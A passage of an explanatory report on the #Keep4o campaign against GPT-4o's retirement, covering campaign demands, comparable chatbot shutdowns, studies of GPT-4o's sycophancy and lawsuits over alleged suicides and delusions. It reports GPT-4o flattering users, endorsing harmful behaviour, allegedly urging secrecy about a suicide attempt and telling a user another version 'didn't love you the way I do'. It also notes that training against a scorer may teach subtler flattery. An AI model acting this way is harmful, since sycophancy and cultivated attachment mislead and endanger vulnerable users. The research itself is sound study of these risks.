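Wu found that the campaign made many demands beyond the one its name suggests. Of the 27,560 posts with a specific demand, 5,132 were only about access to GPT-4o, and 15,947 were only about other things. A post could count under more than one type of demand.

| Demand | Share of posts that made a demand |
|---|---|
| Accountability from OpenAI | 46% |
| Restored or continued access to GPT-4o | 42% |
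| An end to changes in the model's behaviour | 21% |
| Users' control over which model they use | 20% |
| An end to the stigma attached to GPT-4o's users | 13% |
| Recognition of the rights and welfare of users or AI | 12% |
| A fair transition, with notice and adequate replacements | 12% |
| Long-term preservation or independent use | 4% |
| Compensation or other redress | 1% |

Wu counted a post as a demand for accountability if its writer wanted OpenAI to disclose and explain major changes, answer users' concerns or admit the effects of its decisions, but not if it only expressed general distrust. Users who complained of stigma objected to specific incidents. According to Wu, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy during the GPT-5 launch demonstration, and in November 2025 a member of its technical staff, known online as roon, called the model "insufficiently aligned" and hoped it would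 die soon. Campaigners also objected to being described as addicted or delusional.

About a fifth of the posts with a demand asked OpenAI to stop changing the model's behaviour, which is the demand that matters most for the argument over GPT-4o's flaw. Wu's category covers routing, in which OpenAI sent a message to a different model from the one the user had selected, and other changes to configuration, safety mechanisms and behavioural limits. OpenAI had introduced some of these changes to protect users in distress, but the category does not separate objections to safety measures from objections to a general loss of quality. Only 4% of posts asked for long-term preservation or a way to run the model independently, such as open weights (weights that anyone may download and run), although that idea has since received much attention.

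These figures are provisional because Wu has not finished checking them. GPT-4o mini sorted the posts into categories, and so far Wu has tested that sorting only for the reasons people gave. In the test, five language models and one person sorted 200 posts again. The person's agreement with the majority of the models ranged from 0.52 to 0.80 for the six main reasons, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Wu has not yet run the same tests on the demands, so a gap as small as the one between accountability and restored access could close or reverse. Better sorting is much less likely to show that the campaign had only one demand.

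### People who did not post

These studies can't show what most GPT-4o users thought. People who were glad to move to GPT-5, who cancelled quietly, or who worried about a relative's conversations with the model had no reason to post #keep4o. Even if all of Wu's 6,270 accounts belonged to daily GPT-4o users, they would make up less than 5% of the lowest estimate of its daily users in January 2026, about 129,000, and less than 1% of the highest. Lai's finding that 27% of posts expressed attachment therefore doesn't mean that 27% of users were attached. Altman's remark that only a very small percentage of users had such a bond with a model is consistent with all of these findings, though OpenAI has not published the evidence behind it.

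Public posts are also written for an audience. Users who hope to change a company's mind have reason to describe their grief or hardship as strongly as possible, while others may hide an attachment that they expect strangers to mock. When someone writes that GPT-4o relieved their depression, the post shows how much they valued the model, but not whether they got better or why. The posts can show which grounds people gave for objecting and how they combined them. If hundreds of strangers writing in several languages describe the same sort of loss within two days, the reaction isn't limited to a few eccentrics.

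The Reddit study avoids part of the problem because it did not select people by their support for GPT-4o. Rahimzadeh and colleagues compared the shares of positive and negative posts in equal periods before and after each release. After GPT-5's release, the share of positive posts fell by 3.5 percentage points and the share of negative posts rose by 10.3, the worst result for any OpenAI release in the study. Growing themes included anger at removed features and forced upgrades, a sense of declining performance, and frustration at inconsistent answers. Sentiment partly recovered with GPT-5.1, mostly because people complained less about the change rather than because they liked the new model much more.

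The discontent of August 2025 reached well beyond the campaign, but some of it was about GPT-5's faulty launch rather than the loss of GPT-4o. The share of posts about OpenAI that were negative also rose over a longer period, from 27% in late 2022 to 46% by late 2025. Reddit's AI communities attract technically minded early adopters, so they do not represent all users. A survey of a random sample of former GPT-4o users would do much to settle who objected and why, and OpenAI is best placed to run one.

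### The users' case at its strongest

The objectors' case rests on more than fondness for a chatbot. OpenAI made GPT-4o the default for more than a year, gave it a warm manner and sold subscriptions that let users choose between models. People used the product as OpenAI had invited them to. Some had organised their work around it, and others had come to rely on it for company through illness or loneliness, when OpenAI removed it overnight.

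The complaint about too little notice is the easiest to defend. OpenAI gave developers and large organisations time to adapt, so it understood the need, but it gave individual users none in August 2025. The two weeks they got in February were still a short time to rebuild a way of working or end a relationship of a year or more.

Users who said that GPT-4o had no equal substitute were talking about their own uses of it, so a better average test score does not refute them. GPT-5 could be stronger at mathematics and still be worse for a person who wanted a co-author with a particular voice. Wu argues more generally that a newer version can succeed an older one technically without replacing what it did for its users. OpenAI partly conceded this when it said that some subscribers had preferred GPT-4o's warmth. Blind tests can address the separate question of how much of this preference remains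 when people don't know which model they are talking to.

The complaint about having no say is the most fundamental, because it does not depend on how good GPT-4o was. Lai draws on the economist Albert Hirschman's observation that dissatisfied customers can either leave or complain. A phone customer can switch to another company that offers much the same service. But a person who believed that Rui existed only in GPT-4o could not take him to a competitor, since OpenAI alone held the weights, so leaving meant losing him anyway. Users could still complain, but OpenAI had no formal channel through which they could influence a retirement before it was decided. One user told the company, "I want to be able to pick who I talk to." The argument depends only on the principle that people harmed by a decision should have a chance to be heard before it is final, not on whether Rui is a person.

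The objectors' case has weak points. No company can run every old model forever, and each one it keeps takes up processors that could serve other users. Consulting GPT-4o's users would not have obliged OpenAI to keep it. Lost work was the easiest loss to replace, at least for people who could use the API. Some users may feel that nothing equals GPT-4o because they miss a chatbot that rarely contradicts them, and a model without that fault would never feel like an equal substitute. The hardest question in the dispute is whether an attachment formed partly through flattery deserves the same weight as any other, and it can't be answered from the posts.

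### Replika, Soulmate and other losses

People had mourned chatbots before GPT-4o. In February 2023, the maker of Replika, an app that gives each user an AI companion, removed erotic role-play without warning, under pressure over safety and regulation. The companions could still talk, but many users felt that theirs had died or been replaced by a stranger. According to research summarised in Lai's paper, users treated the change as a betrayal, and the dispute quickly shifted from the missing feature to whether the company had any right to remove it.

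The companion app Soulmate shut down in 2023 with about a week's notice. The communication researcher Jaime Banks (2024) collected written answers from 58 of its users around that time, and most described a complicated loss, often as a literal or metaphorical death. Users who saw their companion as a personality or a body of data tried to "reincarnate" it on another service, while those who thought it was inseparable from the app mourned it as gone.

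Lai groups the #Keep4o campaigners with the Soulmate users who believed their companion could not be separated from its platform. That would explain why the campaigners demanded the model back and seldom wrote about moving elsewhere. In Wu's data, too, only 2% of posts were mainly about alternatives. But people who had moved to another service had little reason to keep using the hashtag, so the campaign's posts would underrepresent them. In the Reddit community studied in *My Boyfriend is AI*, one member mentions others who had successfully transferred their companions to GPT-5. Soulmate's users also had nobody to petition after the company closed, whereas OpenAI could still restore GPT-4o.

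Other retirements drew less resistance. In early August 2025, days before GPT-4o's first removal, fans of Claude 3 Sonnet held a mock funeral in San Francisco for the model, which Anthropic had recently retired. The event was partly a joke and did not grow into a campaign the size of #Keep4o. OpenAI's retirement of GPT-4.5 in June 2026 does not appear to have produced one either. Only Pro subscribers had been able to use that model since August 2025, so many fewer people could make it a daily habit than GPT-4o.

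| Case | What users lost | Why | Notice | Help with the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika, February 2023 | Erotic role-play | Safety and regulation | None | None |
| Soulmate, 2023 | The whole service | Changes at the company | About a week | None |
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | The model | Launch of GPT-5 | None | None at first; subscribers got it back within days |
| GPT-4o, February 2026 | The model | Low usage, by OpenAI's account | 15 days | Adjustable warmth in newer models |

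The strongest reactions came when users had come to know a particular character over time, the company ended or altered it against their wishes, and they had no satisfactory way to continue the relationship. The companies' motives varied, and only some gave notice. The number of people affected helps determine whether private grief becomes a public campaign.

A larger comparison, *Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), supports part of this. It covers 30 cases from 2023 to 2026 in which a platform changed or ended people's relationships with an AI. For 19 of them, the researchers collected about 7.1 million posts and comments from related Reddit communities, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. Programs estimated how much of each day's writing expressed anxiety, stress, depression, loneliness, grief or suicidal thoughts. The researchers used three unrelated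 communities, including one about films, to account for general trends.

Language expressing anxiety, stress and suicidal thoughts increased immediately after the changes, and grief-related language became more agitated. Reactions were worse on most measures when a change had removed something that sustained the relationship with the AI. The study classed GPT-4o's withdrawal as this kind of change, but put the sycophantic update of April 2025 in the milder group because the model itself was still available. Reactions were also worse on several measures when the company had offered no practical help, such as a way to export conversations, temporary access to the old version or a refund.

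The results describe communities, not individuals. After a disruption, many upset people who rarely post may start posting, which would raise the share of distressed writing even if nobody's health had changed. Nineteen cases are also few for separating the effects of four risk factors. The programs detect patterns of words and do not diagnose illness.

Do and colleagues single out two factors in their summary, and lack of notice is not one of them. This fits GPT-4o's history, since posting under #keep4o peaked around the announced February retirement rather than the unannounced August removal. But notice gives people time to organise as well as prepare, so more protest need not mean more distress. In an experiment by Kim and colleagues, which Do and colleagues cite, people felt less loss when warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, and the warning helped the most attached people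 more than others.

Control over the ending may matter as well. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (2026), a study of several companion communities, found that users who ended the relationship themselves reached more closure, and that those who saw their companion as most human tended to grieve most. Users who believed a change could be undone got stuck repeatedly trying to fix it. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o within days of its first removal, which gave campaigners good reason to think the second could be undone too.

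## Did people prefer GPT-4o because of its flaw?

The simplest explanation for the demand to bring GPT-4o back is that people enjoyed its flattery. They may also have liked its warmth and either tolerated the flattery or not noticed it, or they may have missed a tool they had learned to use, regardless of its tone. In August 2025, many were also comparing it with a GPT-5 whose router had just failed. Several of these reasons can apply to the same person, so the question is how much each one contributed.

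Each explanation can be tested. If the launch faults caused the preference, it should disappear when people compare the models without ChatGPT's router. If people were loyal to a familiar tool, they should lose most of their preference when they don't know which model is answering. If they wanted to be flattered, they should rate an agreeable answer above a critical one even when both are equally friendly. And if they wanted warmth, they should rate a friendly answer that disagrees with them nearly as high as one that agrees.

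### Was GPT-5 less sycophantic?

OpenAI compared GPT-4o with GPT-5 in its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), a safety document published with GPT-5. It gave each model a fixed set of messages that resembled real ChatGPT traffic and could provoke a bad answer, then scored the answers for sycophancy, where lower is better. GPT-4o scored 0.145, its fast successor, gpt-5-main, scored 0.052, and the slower GPT-5 reasoning model scored 0.040. Because OpenAI chose messages that could cause trouble, 0.145 doesn't mean that GPT-4o flattered people in 14.5% of everyday conversations. OpenAI's description of the test omits the unit of the score, the number of messages, the scoring rules and the margin of error.

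OpenAI also measured sycophancy in live use, with a random sample of answers from early A/B tests. Sycophancy was 69% less common with gpt-5-main than with the latest GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users. These figures are closer to what people experienced, but OpenAI called them preliminary. It also gave only the relative fall, so sycophantic answers could have dropped from about 10% to 3%, or from 1% to 0.3%.

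OpenAI tested GPT-5 for sycophancy itself, after training the model with a reward based on sycophancy scores for its answers to realistic conversations. If a similar scorer produced the published results, GPT-5 may have partly learned to flatter in ways the scorer misses. The A/B tests of April 2025 had a comparable weakness.

OpenAI writes in the system card that system prompts, which it had used to curb GPT-4o's flattery after the April rollback, affect a model's answers less than the further training it gave GPT-5. The GPT-4o that subscribers got back in August therefore probably still tended to flatter users.

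Independent measurements give a less clear picture. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 models on about 3,000 requests for general advice and more than 6,000 statements in which people described potentially harmful behaviour, such as deceiving someone. A language model classified each answer as endorsing what the person had done, not endorsing it, or taking no clear position. The paper's headline endorsement rate leaves out answers with no clear position, which were the majority for both GPT-4o and GPT-5. The published counts also allow a rate that includes every answer.

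| Answers that explicitly endorsed the user's action | GPT-4o | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General advice, as a share of clear positions | 91.3% | 90.9% |
| General advice, as a share of all answers | 19% | 39% |
| Harmful behaviour, as a share of clear positions | 67.4% | 56.6% |
| Harmful behaviour, as a share of all answers | 15% | 4% |

GPT-5 did better than GPT-4o on harmful behaviour, whether the count included every answer or only those that took a clear position. On general advice, the models were level when only clear positions counted, but GPT-5 endorsed users twice as often when every answer counted. Endorsing someone who asks for ordinary advice is often right, but human advisers did so in only 39% of the answers where they took a clear position. The comparison also favours GPT-4o, because Cheng and colleagues used the snapshot of 20 November 2024, which predates the updates that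 Altman blamed for the model's sycophancy. GPT-5 was probably less sycophantic than the GPT-4o it replaced, though still not very critical of users.

### What people chose when they didn't know the model

After GPT-5's launch, Surge AI, a company that sells human evaluations and training data to AI laboratories, paid 490 evaluators to write prompts about personal matters, such as venting, casual conversation or sensitive life advice, and to compare the two models' answers without knowing which was which. Surge called the models through the API, so ChatGPT's router was not involved. It used the alias chatgpt-4o-latest for GPT-4o, so the evaluators judged the version that people missed from the app.

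The evaluators preferred GPT-4o in 48% of 850 conversations and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied. Surge's article calls this a slight preference in one place and a "clear preference" in another. "Slight" is more accurate, though even that may be too strong.

The percentages correspond to about 408 wins for GPT-4o and 366 for GPT-5, out of 774 decided conversations. If the evaluators had no preference and each decided conversation were a coin toss, GPT-4o would win 387 on average, with a standard deviation of √774 / 2, or about 13.9. It actually won about 21 more, which gives z = 21 / 13.9 ≈ 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about 13% of the time. Researchers conventionally want that figure below 5%, which takes a z of about 2. Even the counts most favourable to GPT-4o that fit the rounded percentages give a z of only 1.8. Some evaluators must also have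 rated more than one conversation, and one person's ratings tend to resemble each other, so the evidence is weaker than 774 independent votes would be.

The test could still have missed a small preference, since Surge would have needed roughly 2,700 decided conversations for an 80% chance of confirming a lead of this size. But a large preference is unlikely, at least among these evaluators, because the result is compatible with GPT-4o winning about 49% to 56% of decided conversations. A preference in that range would not explain most of the intensity of the #Keep4o posts.

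The evaluators also marked each answer for faults and recorded sycophancy in 9% of GPT-4o's answers and 2% of GPT-5's. This gap is much too large to be chance, and the fall of nearly 80% is in line with what OpenAI measured in live use. Surge paid for the test itself, but it sells to the kind of company whose models it was judging and benefits when developers think they need more human evaluation.

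Evaluators reacted differently to GPT-4o's manner. One, who had written about a lack of success in dating, preferred GPT-5 because GPT-4o offered reassurance ("you're worthy of love, just as you are") but no constructive feedback. Another found GPT-5's advice useful and logical, but felt that GPT-4o had picked up on a vulnerability in the prompt, as a friend would. In general, evaluators rated GPT-4o as more emotionally intelligent and less robotic, although they marked both models as robotic in more than half of their answers. GPT-5 was better at inviting people to continue the conversation, and some evaluators felt that GPT-4o was trying to get rid of them.

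The evaluators mostly praised GPT-4o's tone. However, Surge's form listed sycophancy only as a problem, and they could mark it only when they noticed it. The figures therefore don't measure how much sycophantic agreement they enjoyed without recognising it.

The evaluators also weren't talking to a character they had shaped over a year, and the models had no memory of them. If GPT-4o had little or no advantage with strangers, much of what the campaigners missed probably came from their own time with it. This argument is indirect, since paid evaluators may differ from devoted users in other ways too.

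### Did the newer models lose empathy?

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (Keeman and Keeman, 2026) tested the campaign's complaint that newer models had become cold. A clinical psychologist wrote 14 scenarios, including grief, loneliness, suicidal thoughts and a teenager looking for an AI friend, each with ten fixed user messages. GPT-4o, the reasoning model o4-mini and the small model GPT-5-mini each ran through every scenario five times, producing 2,100 answers in total. Software built on a language model scored each answer from 1 to 10 on six qualities.

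| Quality | What it covers | GPT-4o | o4-mini | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | Responding to the user's emotional state | 8.73 | 8.80 | 8.83 |
| Crisis detection | Recognising danger and responding to it | 8.41 | 8.93 | 9.20 |
| Advice safety | Avoiding harmful advice and knowing when to defer to professionals | 9.70 | 9.39 | 9.28 |

The differences in empathy were small enough to be chance, but those in crisis detection and advice safety were not. In a scenario about a 17-year-old with a history of self-harm, GPT-4o averaged 3.6 for crisis detection in the second and third exchanges, while GPT-5-mini never fell below 7.8. GPT-4o was more careful with advice. In the scenario about panic attacks, it averaged 9.68 for advice safety, compared with 7.64 for GPT-5-mini.

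Keeman and Keeman conclude that users mistook a change in safety behaviour for a loss of empathy. They suggest that GPT-4o's answers varied more in quality, so people remembered its rare moments of striking insight, while users in a crisis couldn't tell when the model had missed the crisis. They also think that GPT-4o's habit of referring people to a doctor may have come across as care. These ideas are plausible, but Keeman and Keeman didn't test them on users. Empathy scores varied more for o4-mini than for GPT-4o, yet o4-mini inspired no such devotion, which they explain by saying that few people used it for conversation.

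Keeman and Keeman's result for empathy is weaker than their paper's title implies. The system prompt told every model to "be warm", which may have removed the difference users were complaining about. Scores were near 9 out of 10, leaving little room for one model to stand out. They also defined empathy to include validation, so their scale can't distinguish understanding someone from agreeing with them. No human rated the answers, and the scoring software belongs to a company that one of the two researchers founded. The tested models are also a poor match for the ones users were arguing about. GPT-4o through the API was probably an older version than the one in the app, and GPT-5-mini is much smaller than gpt-5-main.

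The gap in crisis detection deserves more weight than the tie in empathy because it was large in the scenarios where detection mattered, and because it concerns something concrete, whether the model responded to signs of danger. But both results depend on the same unvalidated software. If the gap is real, some people preferred a model that was worse at detecting when they were in trouble, and they had no way of knowing it.

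### Do people rate agreement more highly?

Cheng and colleagues came closer to answering the central question with two experiments that controlled how much a chatbot agreed with people. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in a dispute in which Reddit users had judged the person telling the story to be in the wrong, then read an AI answer that either took that person's side or agreed with Reddit. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat their behaviour as either justified or unjustified. The researchers told both versions to be polite, respectful and empathic.

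In both experiments, people rated the agreeing answers about 9% higher in quality, trusted the agreeing model more, and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) later published an expanded version in *Science*, with three experiments and 2,405 participants. Across all three, people rated the agreeing answers 9% to 15% higher in quality, according to The Decoder's *AI sycophancy makes people less likely to apologize*.

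These experiments probably overstate the appeal of flattery. The chatbot that didn't agree had instructions to see the user's behaviour as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". A good adviser would usually be more balanced, and people may dislike being condemned more than they like being praised. The experiments had no neutral chatbot for comparison, so they can't separate the two reactions.

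They do show that people rarely recognised the flattery. When participants wrote about the chatbot after discussing their own conflicts with it, 7% of those who had used the agreeing version described it as objective or unbiased, as did 8% of those who had used the other version. Stanford (2026) attributes this partly to the models' neutral, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed. The model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine desire to understand the relationship. Telling people about the flattery may not be enough to protect them either, according to the experiment in *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026).

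The chatbot that agreed with people also left them more convinced that they had been right and less willing to apologise, so they gave higher ratings to advice that served them worse. But someone can give such a rating without wanting flattery, because they sincerely believe they have had a fair hearing. A GPT-4o user who valued the model's honesty could have been in the same position.

The experiment with imagined disputes is the most useful one for understanding GPT-4o because it varied tone separately from agreement. Cheng and colleagues prepared each answer in a machine-like style and in the style of a close friend. In the machine-like style, people who read an agreeing answer were 0.83 points more willing, on a seven-point scale, to use the model again than people who read a disagreeing one. In the friendly style, the reported coefficients imply a difference of only about 0.26 points.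 For moral trust, meaning belief in the model's integrity and goodwill, the difference fell from 0.61 points to roughly zero.

So a friendly answer that told people they were wrong kept most of the gain from agreement on these two measures. The result needs repeating, because the interaction for willingness to return only just reached statistical significance and people were judging someone else's dispute. Still, it is the best evidence that users could have been nearly as happy with an equally warm and more honest model. But a friendly answer that agreed with people made them just as sure of themselves as a machine-like answer that agreed.

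Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, avoided the extreme contrast by including an ordinary chatbot. They told one version of GPT-5.4-mini, a later OpenAI model, to put accuracy first, one to be mildly sycophantic and one to be strongly sycophantic, and gave a fourth no special instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed each version to accept a falsehood, the accuracy-first version finished with the right answer 82% of the time, the ordinary one 60% and the strongly sycophantic one 9%. Two hundred people then each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version.

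People rated the accuracy-first version 3.66 for respect on a five-point scale, compared with 4.47 for the strongly sycophantic one. They were also less satisfied with it than with any other version. But neither sycophantic version was rated higher than the ordinary one, which was already agreeable. With about 50 people per version, Naveed and Fain could have missed a small benefit from sycophancy. They also point out that their instructions changed tone along with agreement, so the accuracy-first version may have been rated lower because of its tone.

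*Sycophancy Through a Five-Level AI Response Validation Framework* (Yu and Rau, 2026) showed AI answers about personal and workplace conflicts to about 1,000 people. The answers had five levels of support, from critical through neutral and politely supportive to gushing. Trust in the AI and its perceived competence rose with support up to a point and then fell, which fits the ridicule of GPT-4o's April 2025 update.

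### Can training make a model warm without making it sycophantic?

If people mostly wanted warmth, OpenAI could in principle have kept the warmth and removed the flattery, though this is harder to do in training than in a single rewritten answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) trained five models, including a GPT-4o snapshot from August 2024, on real conversations in which they had rewritten the chatbot's answers to sound warmer while aiming to keep the content. They then asked the original and warm versions of each model questions with checkable answers about medicine, general knowledge, common misconceptions and conspiracy theories.

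The warm versions made more errors on every kind of question, by 7.4 percentage points on average. The original models' error rates ranged from 4% to 35%, depending on the model and the task. The paper's abstract gives the increase as 10 to 30 points, which is well above this average. The gap was 11 points when users stated a false belief along with the question, and 11.9 points when they expressed sadness. In one example, a user who feels down about everything asks whether the Earth is flat and adds that they think it is. The original model corrects them, while the warm one offers sympathy and agrees.

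The researchers checked whether the training had damaged the models' general abilities. Scores in general knowledge and mathematics barely changed, except that the smallest model did worse in general knowledge. They also trained three of the models, including GPT-4o, on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. Those versions made about as many errors as the originals or fewer, so the warm style probably caused the extra errors.

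This doesn't prove that warmth and accuracy are incompatible. The rewritten answers contained validating language as well as empathy and informal phrasing, so Ibrahim and colleagues were to some extent training the models to validate people. They also made no separate effort to keep the warm models accurate. In an earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), they reported smaller and less consistent losses of accuracy when they only instructed two models to be warm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues likewise found only a modest rise in inappropriate agreement after training a model on supportive values. Training for warmth alone is likely to increase sycophancy, but developers may be able to avoid much of the increase by also training against it. OpenAI was attempting roughly this when it promised a warmer GPT-5.

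### How far the flaw and the appeal can be separated

None of these experiments recruited people for their attachment to GPT-4o, so any answer about the campaigners involves some guesswork. GPT-5's launch faults can't be the whole explanation, because subscribers were still choosing GPT-4o in January 2026, long after the router was working. Obvious flattery wasn't much of an attraction either, since Surge's evaluators marked it as a fault and Yu and Rau's participants trusted a gushing chatbot less. Agreement that people didn't recognise as flattery probably contributed, since Cheng's participants rated it higher, but the effect was modest even compared with a chatbot that condemned them. Warmth seems to have mattered more than agreement. Familiarity may have mattered most to the campaigners, though nobody has measured it.

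OpenAI could run the missing experiment by letting willing former GPT-4o users talk for several weeks to unlabelled models: the old GPT-4o, a model that has the same manner but disagrees when it should, and a newer model in its normal style. Outside researchers can't do this without OpenAI's help, because they don't have GPT-4o's weights. If people were as content with the second model as with the original, the flaw would not be an important part of GPT-4o's appeal.

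Some users could probably keep what they liked about GPT-4o without its flaw. A novelist who misses its voice as a co-author loses nothing if the model also points out a hole in the plot. But for someone who valued GPT-4o because it always took their side, the flaw was the appeal, and no retraining can remove one and keep the other. Other cases fall in between, because the same words can be kind or misleading depending on facts the model doesn't have. "You're worthy of love, just as you are" is a decent thing to say to someone who is lonely, but the evaluator who received it had hoped to find out what to do differently.

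## What harm has been attributed to GPT-4o, and did bringing it back add to it?

Lawsuits against OpenAI blame GPT-4o for suicides, psychotic delusions and a murder. Most of the alleged harm with a known date occurred before August 2025, while GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. If the allegations are true, that harm counts against OpenAI's decision to release the model and leave it unchanged, but it has little bearing on the decision to bring it back. Bringing GPT-4o back could have caused only harm that came later, and only if the person would have been safer without the model.

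### The lawsuits

Matthew and Maria Raine filed the first of these suits on 26 August 2025, two weeks after GPT-4o's return. Their son Adam, aged 16, had died by suicide in April after months of conversations with ChatGPT. Fortune reported that they blame GPT-4o's humanlike manner and its tendency toward sycophancy. They also allege that it advised him not to tell them about an earlier suicide attempt.

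On 6 November two American legal organisations, the Social Media Victims Law Center and the Tech Justice Law Project, filed seven more suits in California. Four concern people who died by suicide, according to Castanet's *OpenAI faces 7 lawsuits claiming ChatGPT drove people to suicide, delusions*. The other three concern living users. Allan Brooks of Ontario alleges that he used ChatGPT as a tool for more than two years before it changed without warning and drew him into delusions. Jacob Irwin of Wisconsin, who had no previous diagnosis of mental illness, alleges that ChatGPT led to his spending more than 60 days in hospital, as Steakin (2025) reported in *Lawsuit alleges ChatGPT convinced user he could 'bend time,' leading to psychosis*.

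The plaintiffs' lawyers argue that ChatGPT is a defective product and that OpenAI failed to warn people about it. The alleged defects are its memory for intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, heightened sycophancy, pressure on users to keep talking and constant availability. A less sycophantic chatbot could still have the others. The lawyers also allege that OpenAI compressed months of safety testing into a week to launch GPT-4o a day before Google presented a rival, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing* (2026).

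The number of suits has grown. In November 2025, lawyers petitioned for one court to handle eight cases together. The San Francisco Superior Court brought together twelve on 3 February (*Order Re: Petition for Coordination*, 2026). By June there were at least 18, IBTimes UK reported. Lawyers filed four more on 14 October and expect them to join the others (Bernard and Hendrix, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, 2026). That would make at least 22, though not all of them blame GPT-4o.

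Many other suits against OpenAI don't belong in this count. The attorneys general of eight states sued the company on 14 October, as Florida had in June, mainly for claiming that its products were safe. They cite the sycophancy of some of its models as a means of building dependency. The eight complaints, filed in separate courts, share lawyers and long identical passages, so they amount to a single argument. Another 37 suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, allege that OpenAI failed to alert the police to the alleged attacker's conversations, according to NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

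So far, the courts have ruled on procedure, not on whether GPT-4o hurt anyone. In February Judge Stephen Murphy granted the petition, which OpenAI supported and the Raines opposed, and paused the cases until a coordinating judge took over. In August Judge Ethan Schulman approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs' lawyers, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

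A federal judge, Seeborg, has let a separate suit continue alongside the state cases, according to The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. Stein-Erik Soelberg, a former technology worker in Connecticut, killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. His estate alleges that ChatGPT confirmed his belief that she was spying on him. Seeborg reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death and whether it caused his are separate questions.

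OpenAI denies responsibility. In the Raine case, it attributed any harm to Adam's "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" of ChatGPT, according to an NBC News report quoted in Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. The parents of Sam Nelson, a 19-year-old who died of an accidental overdose in May 2025, allege that GPT-4o advised him on combining drugs. CNA's *OpenAI faces lawsuit in California court claiming chatbot gave advice* (2026) reports that OpenAI's spokesperson called the situation heartbreaking and said the conversations took place on a version that was no longer available.

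That reply doesn't address what the model did while people were using it. If Nelson was using GPT-4o, as his parents allege, OpenAI kept offering a model of that name for nine months after his death. His parents also cite a California law that bars AI companies from arguing in their defense that a chatbot caused harm autonomously.

### When the alleged harm occurred

| Date of the alleged harm | People concerned |
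|---|---|
| Before the first removal on 7 August 2025 | Adam Raine, died in April; Sam Nelson, died in May; Alice Carrier, 24, died on 2 July |
| Between April and early November 2025 | Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti, who died; Hannah Madden, Allan Brooks and Jacob Irwin, who survived |
| August 2025 | Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg, who died |
| During 2025 | Michael Lines, 34, survived a suicide attempt |
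| After the restoration | Austin Gordon, 40, found dead on 2 November 2025 |
| After GPT-4o had left ChatGPT | Mathias Habib, 15, died on 22 April 2026 |

It is hard to tell whether the seven people in the second row were harmed before or after the restoration, because the lawyers' petition dates the harm only to "in or after April 2025". Lawyers need time to prepare a suit, so most of the harm probably came well before they filed in November, but some could have followed the restoration. The petition also describes the cases as involving the same version of ChatGPT. They all involved GPT-4o, but OpenAI changed the model behind that name twice in April alone, so someone harmed during the few days of the acutely sycophantic update has a different complaint from someone harmed in July.

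Soelberg's case mainly concerns the original deployment of GPT-4o, although the deaths occurred in the month the model was removed and brought back. Fortune reported that the suit over the killings alleges he was already unstable when he encountered ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", after GPT-4o launched in May 2024. Lines, who has bipolar disorder, alleges that GPT-4o validated his belief that he was Jesus Christ during a manic episode, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT sued for 'fueling delusions'* (2026). He says the conversations took place in 2025.

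In two of the cases, it is uncertain how far GPT-4o was involved. Alice Carrier's mother alleges that her daughter expressed suicidal thoughts to ChatGPT about 41 times between January 2024 and her death. GPT-4o was released in May 2024, so the earliest of those conversations were with an older model. Mathias Habib's parents allege that three months of philosophical conversation with ChatGPT led their son to see death as freedom. On 30 March 2026 he asked it directly about ending his life, according to LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). By then OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from the app for everyone except some organisations. If his parents are right about what happened, retiring GPT-4o did not end this kind of harm.

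The harm alleged in a few suits is even harder to date. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker's Delusion Through ChatGPT* (2026) reports a woman's allegation in April 2026 that a former boyfriend had used GPT-4o to produce false clinical reports about her, which he sent to her family and clients. Two of the October plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, allege that months of conversations brought on psychosis. Tech Justice Law (2026), which represents them, describes them as recovering, but its announcement doesn't date their illnesses.

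The small number of cases after August 2025 isn't evidence that the restored model was safe. Carrier's mother sued 11 months after her daughter's death, and Nelson's parents sued a year after his. California generally allows two years, so families can still sue over events in the autumn and winter of 2025. GPT-4o also had far fewer users after it was restored, because it was no longer the default and free users could not choose it. The number of cases would have fallen steeply even if the model was as dangerous to each user as before.

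### Austin Gordon

Gordon's death is the clearest case of alleged harm after OpenAI brought back GPT-4o. He lived in Colorado and had used ChatGPT for years. His mother, Stephanie Gray, sued in January 2026, and Futurism's *ChatGPT Killed a Man After OpenAI Brought Back “Inherently Dangerous” GPT-4o, Lawsuit Claims* (2026) describes the transcripts in her complaint. By the end of 2024, he was calling the chatbot Juniper and it was calling him Seeker. GPT-5 frustrated him, and on 12 August 2025, with GPT-4o available again, he greeted "the old model" with relief. ChatGPT answered that it had "felt the break too" and that the other version "didn't love you the way I do".

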